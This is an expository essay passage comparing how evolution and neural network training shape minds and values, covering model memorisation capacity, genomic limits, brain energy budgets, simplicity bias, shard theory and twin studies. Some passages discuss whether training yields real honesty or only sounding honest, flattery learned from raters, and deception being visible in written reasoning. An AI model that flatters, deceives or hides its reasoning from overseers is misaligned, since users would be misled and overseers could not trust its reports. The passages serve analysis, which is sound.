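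The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of sequences. The amount the models stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the amount stored per weight only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the sequences.

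Other estimates range from about 0.8 to 4 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 when models memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. The highest measurement on one model was 2 bits per weight, which is a lower bound because training was short.

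At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 3.6 gigabytes, about five times the most the human genome could hold. A model with a trillion weights could store 450 gigabytes. Both totals assume that the 3.6-bit figure, which was measured on much smaller models, holds at these sizes.

Pretraining has a bottleneck too, because the training text contains more information than a model can store. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If we assume that each token adds an average of 2 bits that even a good model could not have predicted, the text contains about 3.75 terabytes of information, a thousand times what the model can hold. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised small training sets and began to improve on unseen text only once the set exceeded their capacity. This may be because a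 model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common, much as Zador argues for the genome.

| What | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Human genome, every base | 750 megabytes |
| Part of it under detectable selection | at most 110 megabytes |
| Full list of connections in the cortex | 260 to 400 terabytes |
| Storage in a model with 8 billion weights | 3.6 gigabytes |
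| New information in its training text | 3.75 terabytes |
| A million pass-or-fail rewards | at most 125 kilobytes |

The last row shows how little information rewards carry. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average, so a million attempts provide only about 10 kilobytes. Zador quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning from reward is just the cherry on top. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. He argues that evolution succeeded with such a limited signal because it could draw on the lives of quadrillions of individuals.

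But a few bits can have a large effect on a network that already has many abilities. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of a million. If pretraining has already produced the behaviour developers want, they may need to supply very little information to make the model adopt it.

### From storage to values

A wide channel can produce identical results and a narrow one varied results, like the printing press and the coin toss earlier. A standard identity from information theory separates the two sources of spread:

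H(V) = I(V; E) + H(V | E)

Let V be the set of values that a run produces and E its environment or training data. H(V) measures how much V varies across runs, in bits, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the values a run produced. I(V; E) is the part of this variation that comes from differences in the environment or data, and H(V | E) is the part that remains when E is fixed, which comes from chance. The width of the channel from environment to mind sets a maximum for I(V; E) only, and no minimum for either term. Runs that share the same data differ only by chance.

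The genome can store so much information that its size barely constrains innate values. Suppose a species has 100 innate drives, each taking 10,000 bits to specify. Together they would take up 125 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the DNA under detectable selection. Even 30 bits could distinguish a billion different sets of values. But the genome is too small to specify extremely intricate innate values, such as a separate rule for every situation an animal might meet.

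A small genome could still reduce the spread if it favoured simple values and the same values were simplest in every species. But how simple a value is depends on the wiring a lineage already has. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how evolution duplicates existing modules and puts the copies to new uses, so a value that takes a small genetic change in one species might need a large one in another. The same problem applies to the argument that a small genome favours real honesty over feigned honesty. Simple values also need not be human ones. For example, making a lion kill a rival's cubs may take no more DNA than making him adopt them.

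A trained network can store enough information to allow many more outcomes, but its data may give it the same content every time. Two networks that have memorised the same random sequences will make the same predictions about them, even if their weights are completely different. If they had memorised different sequences, they would have almost no content in common, although their capacity would be the same. Similarly, models from different developers should have more similar values if they are trained on overlapping text, to the extent that the text determines values at all.

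The main effect of the genome's small size may be that animals must learn more from experience. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals with tighter genomic limits should change more in response to their environment after birth, because learning has to supply what the genes cannot. Humans learn much of this from other people. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 110 megabytes, assuming 6 bits per word. This is roughly the capacity of the DNA under detectable selection, and it excludes everything else the person sees and hears.

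A single sentence can pass on a food taboo, and a society can drop the taboo within a generation without any change in its genes. Even if evolution ran again and produced the same human genome, the resulting people might therefore value different things. Language models get much of this cultural information directly, because people have written it down. They get information about the genome and the brain circuits it builds only to the extent that these show in what people write.

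## Which designs development, energy and architecture favour

A genome or a set of weights could encode a huge number of minds, but evolution and training can reach some much more easily than others. An evolved brain has to grow from a single cell, run on energy from food, and descend from ancestors that all lived long enough to breed. A trained network has to fit the design its engineers chose and their budget for computing. Evolution and training also produce simple designs more often than complicated ones, and people disagree about whether this makes trained minds likely to be honest.

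### Growing a brain

Development turns mutations in DNA into changes in an animal's body, and it makes some of these changes common and others practically impossible. Centipede species have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, for example, but almost never an even number of pairs, apparently because of the way their segments form. *The logic of monsters* quotes the standard definition of a developmental constraint, which John Maynard Smith, Pere Alberch and other biologists wrote in 1985. They defined it as a bias toward producing some variants rather than others, or a limit on how much variants can differ, that results from the makeup or dynamics of the developmental system.

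The word "bias" is problematic because it implies an unbiased case for comparison, and *The logic of monsters* points out that it is unclear what variation would look like without the influence of development. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development* traces the idea of a constraint to Stephen Jay Gould, who used "constraint" for causes of change, or limits on it, that lie outside a favoured theory. On this view, development looks like a constraint only to someone who expected selection alone to explain the shapes of animals.

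Each step in brain development depends on earlier ones, so a change to an early step affects much of what follows. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* concludes that some changes may be hard or impossible to produce. The olfactory bulb, which processes smell, seems to be less tightly controlled than other parts of the brain. Even with these limits, the relative sizes of brain structures came to differ greatly between groups of mammals.

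Biologists disagree about whether development affects only the route evolution takes or also where it ends. In the classic picture, fitness is a landscape with a height for every combination of traits, and a population climbs to a nearby peak. Development can change the route but not the position of the peak. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a newer theory in which development ties traits together so strictly that heritable variation exists only along one path through the landscape. The population then stops at a high point on that path, which may be well below the peak.

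In an invented example, fitness is highest when two traits, x and y, are both 0, and it falls as x² + y² rises. If development always makes x equal to 1 + y, the best point a population can reach is x = 0.5 and y = −0.5. If development instead makes x equal to 1 + 2y, the best point is x = 0.2 and y = −0.4, even though selection is the same. If the newer theory is right, two runs of evolution under identical selection could produce different brains because their ancestors developed differently.

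Every ancestor also had to survive and reproduce. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the fibres behind and no blind spot. Vertebrates have probably never switched because an eye partway between the two arrangements would see worse than either. The same requirement limits motives, because a lineage could not pass through a stage of indifference to food and predators on its way to some other set of values. This narrows the range of evolved values, but the range still includes values as different as those of lions, locusts and humans.

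### Feeding a brain

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. In early childhood, the brain uses up to half of the energy the body needs at rest, according to Jamadar (2025). A brain with twice as many neurons needs roughly twice as much energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%.

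*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how rodent grey matter uses energy. Neurons signal by sending electrical pulses, called action potentials, along their fibres. At a synapse, a pulse releases a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate, which lets charged atoms into the next neuron. Pumping those atoms back out takes most of the energy. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised the figures for the cortex.

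| Use of signalling energy | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping neurons charged at rest | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | about 6% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change comes from one measurement. The 2001 estimate used data from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, where a pulse lets in about four times as much sodium as it needs. In the cortex of mammals the ratio is only 1.24. Multiplying the 47% by 1.24/4 reduces it to 14.6 parts and the total from 100 to 67.6, which makes the new share about 22%. The budget may change again, because *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that recycling the packets that hold transmitter may use more energy than these estimates assume.

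Attwell and Laughlin predicted that such energy demands would favour sparse activity, with no more than 15% of neurons active at once. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. A large brain therefore uses most of its energy whether or not it is working on a task.

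Energy limits the size and wiring of evolved brains much more directly than their values, since a brain presumably uses about as much energy whatever it values. But energy could affect values indirectly. If a child's brain needs half of the body's energy for years, others have to find much of the child's food, which would favour adults who care for the young. This might also hold for large-brained species elsewhere, unless they provided the energy in some other way, such as in a very large egg.

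### The cost of wiring

Brains also need more resources to send signals over longer distances. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites the large volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, as a sign of how much brains devote to communication. Evolution has favoured arrangements that limit these demands.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* tested whether spatial limits would make an artificial network more like a brain. The researchers gave recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, the geometry of the human brain and trained them on a cognitive task without directly rewarding resemblance to real brains. The networks first developed stable, brain-like wiring and later predicted activity in brain scans that the researchers had set aside.

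Networks without a spatial layout did not predict the scans. A layout that only made neighbouring units behave alike was not enough either, because the regions had to be in their true positions. The networks took on the brain's geometry early in training, then lost some of it as they learned the task. Some features of brains may therefore come from having to fit a working network into a limited space, and training under the same limits can produce them too. The experiment compared wiring and activity, so it doesn't show whether similar limits would also lead to similar values.

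### The fixed frame of a trained network

Engineers choose a network's architecture before training starts. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, each of which performs about four operations in sequence. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It uses these figures to estimate that the model takes at most about 500 steps in a row to produce each token, although it does billions of calculations in parallel. Gradient descent can change any of the model's weights, but it can't add layers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives natural selection an advantage, because mutations can change how genes build the whole organism, which sometimes leads to deeper and more powerful tricks.

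Brains are also limited in how many steps they can take in a row. A neuron takes roughly 5 milliseconds to respond to another, so recognising a face in half a second leaves time for only about 100 steps. People can take more steps by thinking for longer, and a language model can do so by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 500,000 steps.

In pretraining, the text already supplies each next token, so the model cannot write out reasoning before predicting it. Yudkowsky and Soares offered what they called a "wild guess" that language models of 2024 were mostly enormous collections of shallow patterns, with some deeper structures among them. By August 2025 they already thought the newest models were less shallow, and the description no longer fits models that reason at length. The limit on computation per token may still matter for values.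 A habit of flattery fits easily within that limit, but a deception that takes thousands of steps to plan would have to pass through the model's written reasoning, where people could in principle notice it.

Running a model uses energy too, and as in brains, much of it goes to moving information around. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. At that rate, fetching Llama's 405 billion weights once, at 16 bits each, would take about 130 joules, which a human brain uses in six or seven seconds. Operators reduce the energy used by keeping weights in more efficient memory and by serving many users with each fetch. Many recent models also use only a small part of their weights for any one token, much as most neurons in a brain are quiet at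 any moment.

An animal with a wasteful brain needs more food and may leave fewer offspring, so natural selection acts directly on the brain's energy use. For a trained network, engineers take energy use into account when they choose its size and design. Within that design, gradient descent normally does not push the network to use less energy, because the error it lowers has no term for energy.

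A half-trained network also doesn't have to survive. Training starts from random weights that produce gibberish, whereas an animal that helpless would die without parents. A network can therefore pass through stages that would have ended an evolved lineage, as long as small changes to its weights can still reduce its error. Training doesn't require hunger or fear of death at any stage. If a trained model values its own survival, it must have acquired that value from its data or rewards, or as a means to something else, and some developers' models might have it while others' don't.

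### Why mutation finds simple forms

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a thousand digits that repeats 01 has low complexity because a short program can print 01 five hundred times. A string of a thousand random digits usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) use monkeys at typewriters to explain why this matters for evolution. A monkey at a typewriter with M keys has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular thousand-digit string. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the repeating string by typing the short program's 21 characters, a 1 in M²¹ chance. Random mutations are like the monkey's typing,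 and development is like the computer.

A small invented genome shows the same effect. It has 20 positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. One shape requires particular values at 5 positions and leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 genomes produce it. Another shape requires particular values at 15 positions, so only 2⁵ = 32 genomes produce it. A random genome is about a thousand times more likely to produce the first shape, even if neither shape helps the organism.

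The general result is an upper limit on the probability P(p) that a random genome produces a form p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b)

K̃(p) is a practical estimate of the form's complexity, because nobody can compute the exact value in general. The constants a and b depend on the developmental system but not on the form. The limit applies under fairly general conditions, including that there are far more genomes than forms and that the rules of development don't grow much more complicated as the system grows. The limit is a maximum, but most forms found by random sampling lie close to it.

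Johnston and colleagues tested the idea with simulated square tiles that stick together along matching edges, a simple model of how proteins assemble. The genome specified up to 16 kinds of tile, and selection favoured shapes made of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. On average, each of the 17 arose about 230,000 times more often than if all the shapes were equally likely.

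Natural RNA shows a similar pattern. RNA strands 30 letters long can fold into about 3 million different structures, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them, and these tend to be simple. The structures that random sequences fold into most often also tend to be the most common in the database (a correlation of 0.71). Selection still plays a role, but mutation seems to produce mostly simple structures for it to act on.

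### Why networks find simple functions

Neural networks have the same kind of bias. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, treated a network's weights as the genome and the function it computes as the form. They argued that networks meet most of the conditions for the same limit, since there are usually many more settings of the weights than distinct functions, and the relation between the two is nonlinear. The condition they understood least is that the relation must not scramble its inputs as a pseudorandom number generator does, and they left open exactly when this holds.

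Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strong the bias has to be. Their networks learned functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes or a no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They estimated a function's complexity by how short a standard compression method could make its list.

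Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and almost all of them do no better than guessing on the other half. The trained networks did much better than guessing when the target was simple, so something besides the training examples must have kept them from learning functions that fail on the other half.

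The number of functions with complexity K grows in proportion to 2^K, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. But in an ordinary network with random weights, the probability of each function shrinks in proportion to 2^(−K). The two trends cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of low, medium or high complexity. If the probability shrank slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simplest ones.

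To test this, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. In the altered network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were too many complicated functions for this bias to offset. Like the ordinary network, the altered one learned to make no mistakes on its training examples, but it did much worse on unseen inputs when the target was simple. On one task, all the altered networks in 10,000 samples were more complex than the ordinary ones, with the dividing line at a complexity of about 70. Wider starting weights also hurt performance on handwritten digits and small photographs. So a network's design and starting weights can strongly affect which function it learns from the same data.

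Most of this bias does not come from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training produces a given function about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the same data. Johnston and colleagues cite the same work in support of their account of evolution. In both evolution and training, simple outcomes are common because many genomes or weight settings produce them. The two lines of research share several authors, including Ard Louis, so their agreement is less independent than it may look.

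| | Evolved forms | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | genome | weights |
| What comes out | shape of a molecule or tile assembly | answers to every possible input |
| Measure of complexity | kinds of edge needed, or compressed length | compressed length of the list of answers |
| Example of the bias | 17 of 13 million shapes make up 30% of outcomes | simplest functions over 10²⁵ times as likely as average |

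### Would selection or training produce real honesty?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that both processes favour simple solutions, but think natural selection does so much more sharply. They use this difference to explain why some humans care about honesty for its own sake and why trained AIs probably won't. Their argument has five steps:

1. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as honest and friendly.
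2. They had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe.
3. Selection had to encode each innate tendency in a handful of genes, which could not hold a complete guide to lying.
4. Genes that make an animal really care about honesty are a short way to make it look honest, so selection sometimes favoured them.
5. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can make a model sound honest without making it care.

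They conclude that AIs trained in an exact copy of our ancestors' environment would still not turn out like us.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because the human genome has room for a great many detailed drives, and a guide to lying needn't be in the genes at all. The rule "be honest unless nobody will find out" is hardly longer than "be honest". Children can learn from experience when people find out, and most do learn to lie.

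The second step doesn't depend on storage, and may be the stronger part of the argument. An ancestor willing to lie but bad at judging when it was safe would often have been caught, and could have lost more in trust than they gained by lying. Honesty would then have been the better policy for a long time. A model early in training is also a poor judge of when a false answer will be accepted. But gradient descent keeps adjusting every weight as the model improves, so an early habit of honesty may not last if lying later lowers the error.

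A simple rule that is slightly wrong is also more likely to survive natural selection than gradient descent. Suppose that lying benefits an animal in one situation out of a hundred. An animal that is always honest misses that gain, but if the loss of offspring is slight enough, chance will outweigh selection and the simple rule can survive. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer a flattering falsehood in one case out of a hundred, each such case produces an error that pushes the weights towards the exception. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, a function that gets even one training example wrong is excluded, however simple it is. Ordinary training is less strict, but detailed feedback still makes it harder for an approximately right value to stay simple. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, although the argument here relies on feedback and not on the size of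 the genome.

Critics of such arguments reply that trained networks are biased towards simple functions too. Countless networks could sound honest in training without being honest, but that does not make a dishonest one likely, because they are not all equally probable. In the yes-or-no experiment, almost all of the 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training half were useless, yet the networks still found good ones. If caring about honesty is simpler than storing a separate pattern for every conversation, training should favour it.

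This reply is a good answer to the claim that almost anything could come out of training, but the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developers wanted. "Say what is true" and "say what the listener will accept as true" are about equally short, and they produce the same answers whenever the listener knows the facts. If the training examples include only cases like that, the data can't distinguish the two rules, and the network will tend to learn whichever is simpler for it to represent.

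A preference for simplicity can lead to the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that work in training and fail elsewhere. Mingard and colleagues' networks with the ordinary, stronger bias towards simplicity tended to settle on functions simpler than the correct one. A network might similarly learn a value without some of its important exceptions, such as the allowances honesty makes for tact and other people's secrets.

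Like the genomic bottleneck, a bias towards simplicity may reduce spread without reducing distance. Getting the intended rule requires training examples that exclude the simpler alternatives, and developers may not know which alternatives to look for. The bias also does not remove all of the spread. In the yes-or-no experiment, a thousand networks with different random starting weights learned many different functions.

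### From shapes and test functions to values

The evidence for a simplicity bias in evolution comes mostly from molecules and simulations. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends it to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a toy model of how bodies develop. The paper adds that the bias will be harder to demonstrate in real development, which is harder to analyse and offers less data. Johnston and colleagues warn that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect, because mutation and existing variation can then move the trait in almost any direction. Most behavioural traits are like this, so innate values may be among the traits the result applies to least.

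The same researchers acknowledge in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) that it is an open question whether the bias extends to brains. They accept that an asymmetrical brain may work better, in which case selection would push against the bias. They also suggest testing two predictions. Earlier brains should be simpler than later ones, because evolution has had more time to find rare, complicated variants, and random mutations should tend to make brains simpler. Both predictions concern a brain's structure, and a brain with a simple structure could still have complicated values.

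The measurements of trained networks cover yes-or-no functions and small images. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces. The networks they measured also started from random weights, whereas post-training starts from a model already trained on text about honesty, flattery and fraud. A rule that would be very complicated for a random network might need only a small change in a model that already has the relevant concepts. This could make human values easy to learn, but it would also make a convincing imitation of them easy to learn.

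The two limits also don't show which process favours simplicity more sharply. The constant a, which sets how quickly probability falls as complexity rises, varies between systems and depends on how researchers measure complexity. A unit of complexity is one more kind of sticky edge in the tile experiment and one more bit of compressed output in the network experiment. Testing the claim that selection favours simplicity much more strongly would require two values that do equally well under both processes, a common measure of their complexity, and a count of how often each process produces the simpler one.

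## How genes shape values through lifetime learning

Genes influence what adults value mainly by building the systems that children use to learn values. A child's love of orange juice is an example. Genes build taste receptors that respond to sugar and an innate circuit that turns their signals into reward, especially when the child is hungry. Genes also build a cortex that can learn but has no concept of juice at birth. The child learns what a juice carton looks like, where her parents keep it and what to call it. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the sweet taste, and eventually she wants juice and asks for it.

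Natural selection directly shaped only part of this process. Ancestors who found ripe fruit rewarding probably ate better and left more offspring, but liking cartons gave no ancestor an advantage. Researchers disagree about how many human values arise in this indirect way.

### Why genes cannot point to a concept

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot attach a value directly to a learned concept. One of his examples is the fear of death. To create it directly, genes would have to build a circuit that responds to thoughts about death with fear, and that circuit would need a connection to the neurons that represent death. But children form the concept years after birth, and it probably involves different neurons in each child, so genes have no fixed target for the connection. Sweetness doesn't pose this problem because signals from the tongue always arrive along the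 same nerves.

Turner compares this to a problem in AI. Before training a network, engineers cannot write a program that will find the network's concept of a tree, because they don't know which weights will encode it. Turner thinks genes may have solved this problem in a way that engineers could copy, solved it in a way that they couldn't, or not solved it. He favours the third possibility and infers that people have no innate detectors for thoughts about power, infidelity or family. He put the chance that genes have direct access to several such thoughts at about 3%.

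One objection is that a concept might form in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth use parts of their brains very differently from sighted people, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else, yet they still care about others. This is good evidence against a single circuit wired to one location, but it doesn't rule out a set of cruder detectors for faces, voices or touch.

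Imprinting in birds shows how a crude detector can be enough. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, and then stays attached to that individual. Its genes provide only a rough description of what to follow and a short period in which to apply it. The gosling usually attaches to its mother, but sometimes to a passing human.

### Innate circuits that learn what to respond to

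Steven Byrnes has developed a more general answer, most recently in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with mostly random connections. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains the innate reward system, and genes specify the steering subsystem's circuits in detail. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis. The researcher who wrote the essay had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

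The two subsystems meet in circuits that Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Such a circuit receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict an innate reaction, such as the response to sugar. When the reaction occurs without being predicted, the error strengthens the connections that carry signals about whatever the child was perceiving or thinking about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each drink of juice removes a tenth of the remaining error. If a full reaction is 1 and the prediction starts at 0, it reaches 0.65 after ten drinks and 0.9 after 22. By then, the sight of the juice carton alone can set off the reaction.

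This avoids Turner's problem, because genes only have to connect the predictor to a broad region of the cortex and to a fixed training signal. Learning then picks out the neurons that represent juice, wherever in that region they have formed the concept. A fear of death could arise in the same way if a child learns that death is associated with pain and separation, which already trigger innate reactions. Byrnes doubts, however, that humans have an innate fear of death.

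Other people's feelings are harder to explain, since nobody has a sense organ for someone else's pleasure. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes roughly these steps:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact, and predictors extend the response to thoughts about people who are absent.
2. The response briefly turns attention away from the child's own bodily sensations.
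3. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore likely to be one the other person seems to have.
4. A predictor that learned from the child's own pleasure now responds to the other person's.
5. The steering subsystem turns this into reward if the other person counts as a friend, and into the opposite if they count as an enemy.

A child would then feel pleased to see a friend enjoying juice and annoyed to see an enemy enjoying it. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. Eye contact is one of its strongest triggers, and people who make eye contact with a child are usually thinking about her, so the pleasure she detects is often about her.

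On this account, the same innate circuit can produce different values in different people. Someone whose circuit responds mainly to eye contact and direct address would come to care more about admiration, while someone whose circuit responds even to glimpses of strangers and distant voices would develop more compassion.

Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has not identified most of the neurons involved. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them, but notes that a simpler mechanism, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks, could explain this behavior.

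### From rewards to competing values

Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory describes what happens after reward attaches to concepts. *Shard theory is it true for humans* gives their example of a baby who enjoys juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, move towards it and work out where it might be. Each step brings reward, so the baby becomes more likely to repeat it in similar situations. The result is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions, activated by certain situations. On this theory, an adult's values are a large collection of shards.

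*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, applies the same idea to friendship. A friend's smile produces reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this forms a shard that favours spending time with friends.

Several shards can be active at once, and each favours some plans over others. A girl may want the last of the juice but also want her brother to be happy, and what she does depends on which influence is stronger. Lampreys choose between actions in a similar way. Separate brain regions for tracking prey or fleeing predators send competing signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, which lets the strongest through. This supports the idea that shards compete, but it does not show that humans learn values in the way the theory describes.

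According to shard theory, rewards create a person's values, but the person usually doesn't value reward itself. Someone who has learned to care about her friends would probably refuse a drug that gave her the same pleasure but made her forget them. Which values form depends on what the person was doing and thinking when rewards arrived. Early experience could matter a great deal, because a child who already loves sweets will seek out more of them, while one who loves music will seek other rewards.

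The theory is hard to test because Pope and Turner did not specify how to find a shard in a brain or measure its strength. Without such methods, it is too easy to explain any adult value afterwards by imagining a suitable history of rewards.

### What twin studies measure

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His main evidence was heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

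Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are:

heritability = 2(r₁ − r₂)

effect of shared family environment = 2r₂ − r₁

Suppose the correlation in how much twins like sweet food is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The estimated heritability is then 0.5, and the estimated effect of the shared family is zero. These estimates assume, among other things, that families treat fraternal twins as similarly as they treat identical twins.

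These invented figures are close to the real average. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that heritability averaged 0.49 and that sharing a family usually had a negligible effect. Many of these traits were physical or medical, but he also cites a heritability of about 0.40 for personality, from 134 studies, and moderate figures for political, religious and moral attitudes. In other animals, 476 estimates of the heritability of behaviour averaged 0.24.

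A value can be highly heritable even if no gene specifies it. If a common gene variant made sugar taste weaker, carriers would get less reward from cake and end up liking it less. A twin study would then find that love of cake is heritable, although the gene affects only a receptor on the tongue. Turner similarly points out that mathematical ability is heritable, but that evolution is unlikely to have built it in. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values, and said that shard theory is about how they do so, not how much.

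Heritability can also be low for traits that genes build reliably. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people with fewer than two lost a leg to injury or disease. Genes therefore explain little of the variation in leg number. Strong selection uses up heritable variation, so high heritability is not evidence that selection has fixed a value.

Miller's strongest evidence is that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, and that of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. He argued that heritability should fall as people grow up if genes only set up crude rewards at birth and experience shaped the rest. Byrnes replied that he would expect the rise if people differ in their innate rewards. A young child eats what her parents serve, but an adult chooses her own food, friends and books, and has had time to find the ones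 that suit her. Innate rewards also change as the body matures, for example at puberty.

Miller also argued that natural selection doesn't need to locate a concept, because it works by keeping whichever variants succeed, which is how it produced the spine and the heart. This is true, but the spine, unlike the concept of death, always grows in the same place. Pope replied that he and Turner meant that selection has limited mechanisms available, not that it can't affect values. Miller's evidence that genes influence the whole cortex also fits Byrnes's account, since Byrnes accepts that the large-scale wiring is innate and claims only that local connections start out random.

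If the correlation between identical twins' values is 0.5, the typical difference between them is √(1 − 0.5), or about 71%, of the typical difference between two people chosen at random. Some of that difference is measurement error, but people with the same genes who grow up in the same home can still end up with quite different values.

### How learning can guide evolution

Learning also affects which genes spread. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated animals whose brains had 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene could make its connection present or absent, or leave it as a switch for the animal to set during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible wirings was useful. The animals learned by trying random switch settings, and stopped if they found the right wiring. They did not pass these settings on to their offspring.

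Evolution without learning never solved the problem, because an animal with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none. Learning made partial solutions useful. An animal with ten genes right and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, or about 62% over a thousand guesses. An animal with only five switches needs 32 guesses on average. It finds the right wiring sooner and leaves more offspring, so the correct genes spread. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, says learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

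The last few switches tended to stay learnable, because animals could set them so quickly that innate settings brought little further benefit. If this applies to values, those that nearly every child learns easily may remain learned. The target in the simulation also stayed the same in every generation. An innate reward for sweetness could evolve because sugar was a source of energy long before humans existed, but the places where a child will find it keep changing.

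Hinton and Nowlan's animals also had to recognise success when they reached it. Learning cannot guide evolution until animals have this ability, so they need something like a goal from the start. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals ancestors had to work towards. They acknowledge that their problem was an extreme case, and that learning's effect on evolution matters little if evolution can improve a brain step by step without learning.

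### Evolving what to learn from

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which goals could evolve. Their agents lived in a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. One chose the agent's actions, starting with inherited weights that changed through learning. The other scored every situation, using inherited weights that stayed fixed for life. Learning made an action more likely in similar situations if the score rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. The second network was therefore an innate reward system. Selection shaped what it rewarded without anyone specifying that food should be rewarding, because agents whose networks rewarded dangerous things tended to die before they could reproduce.

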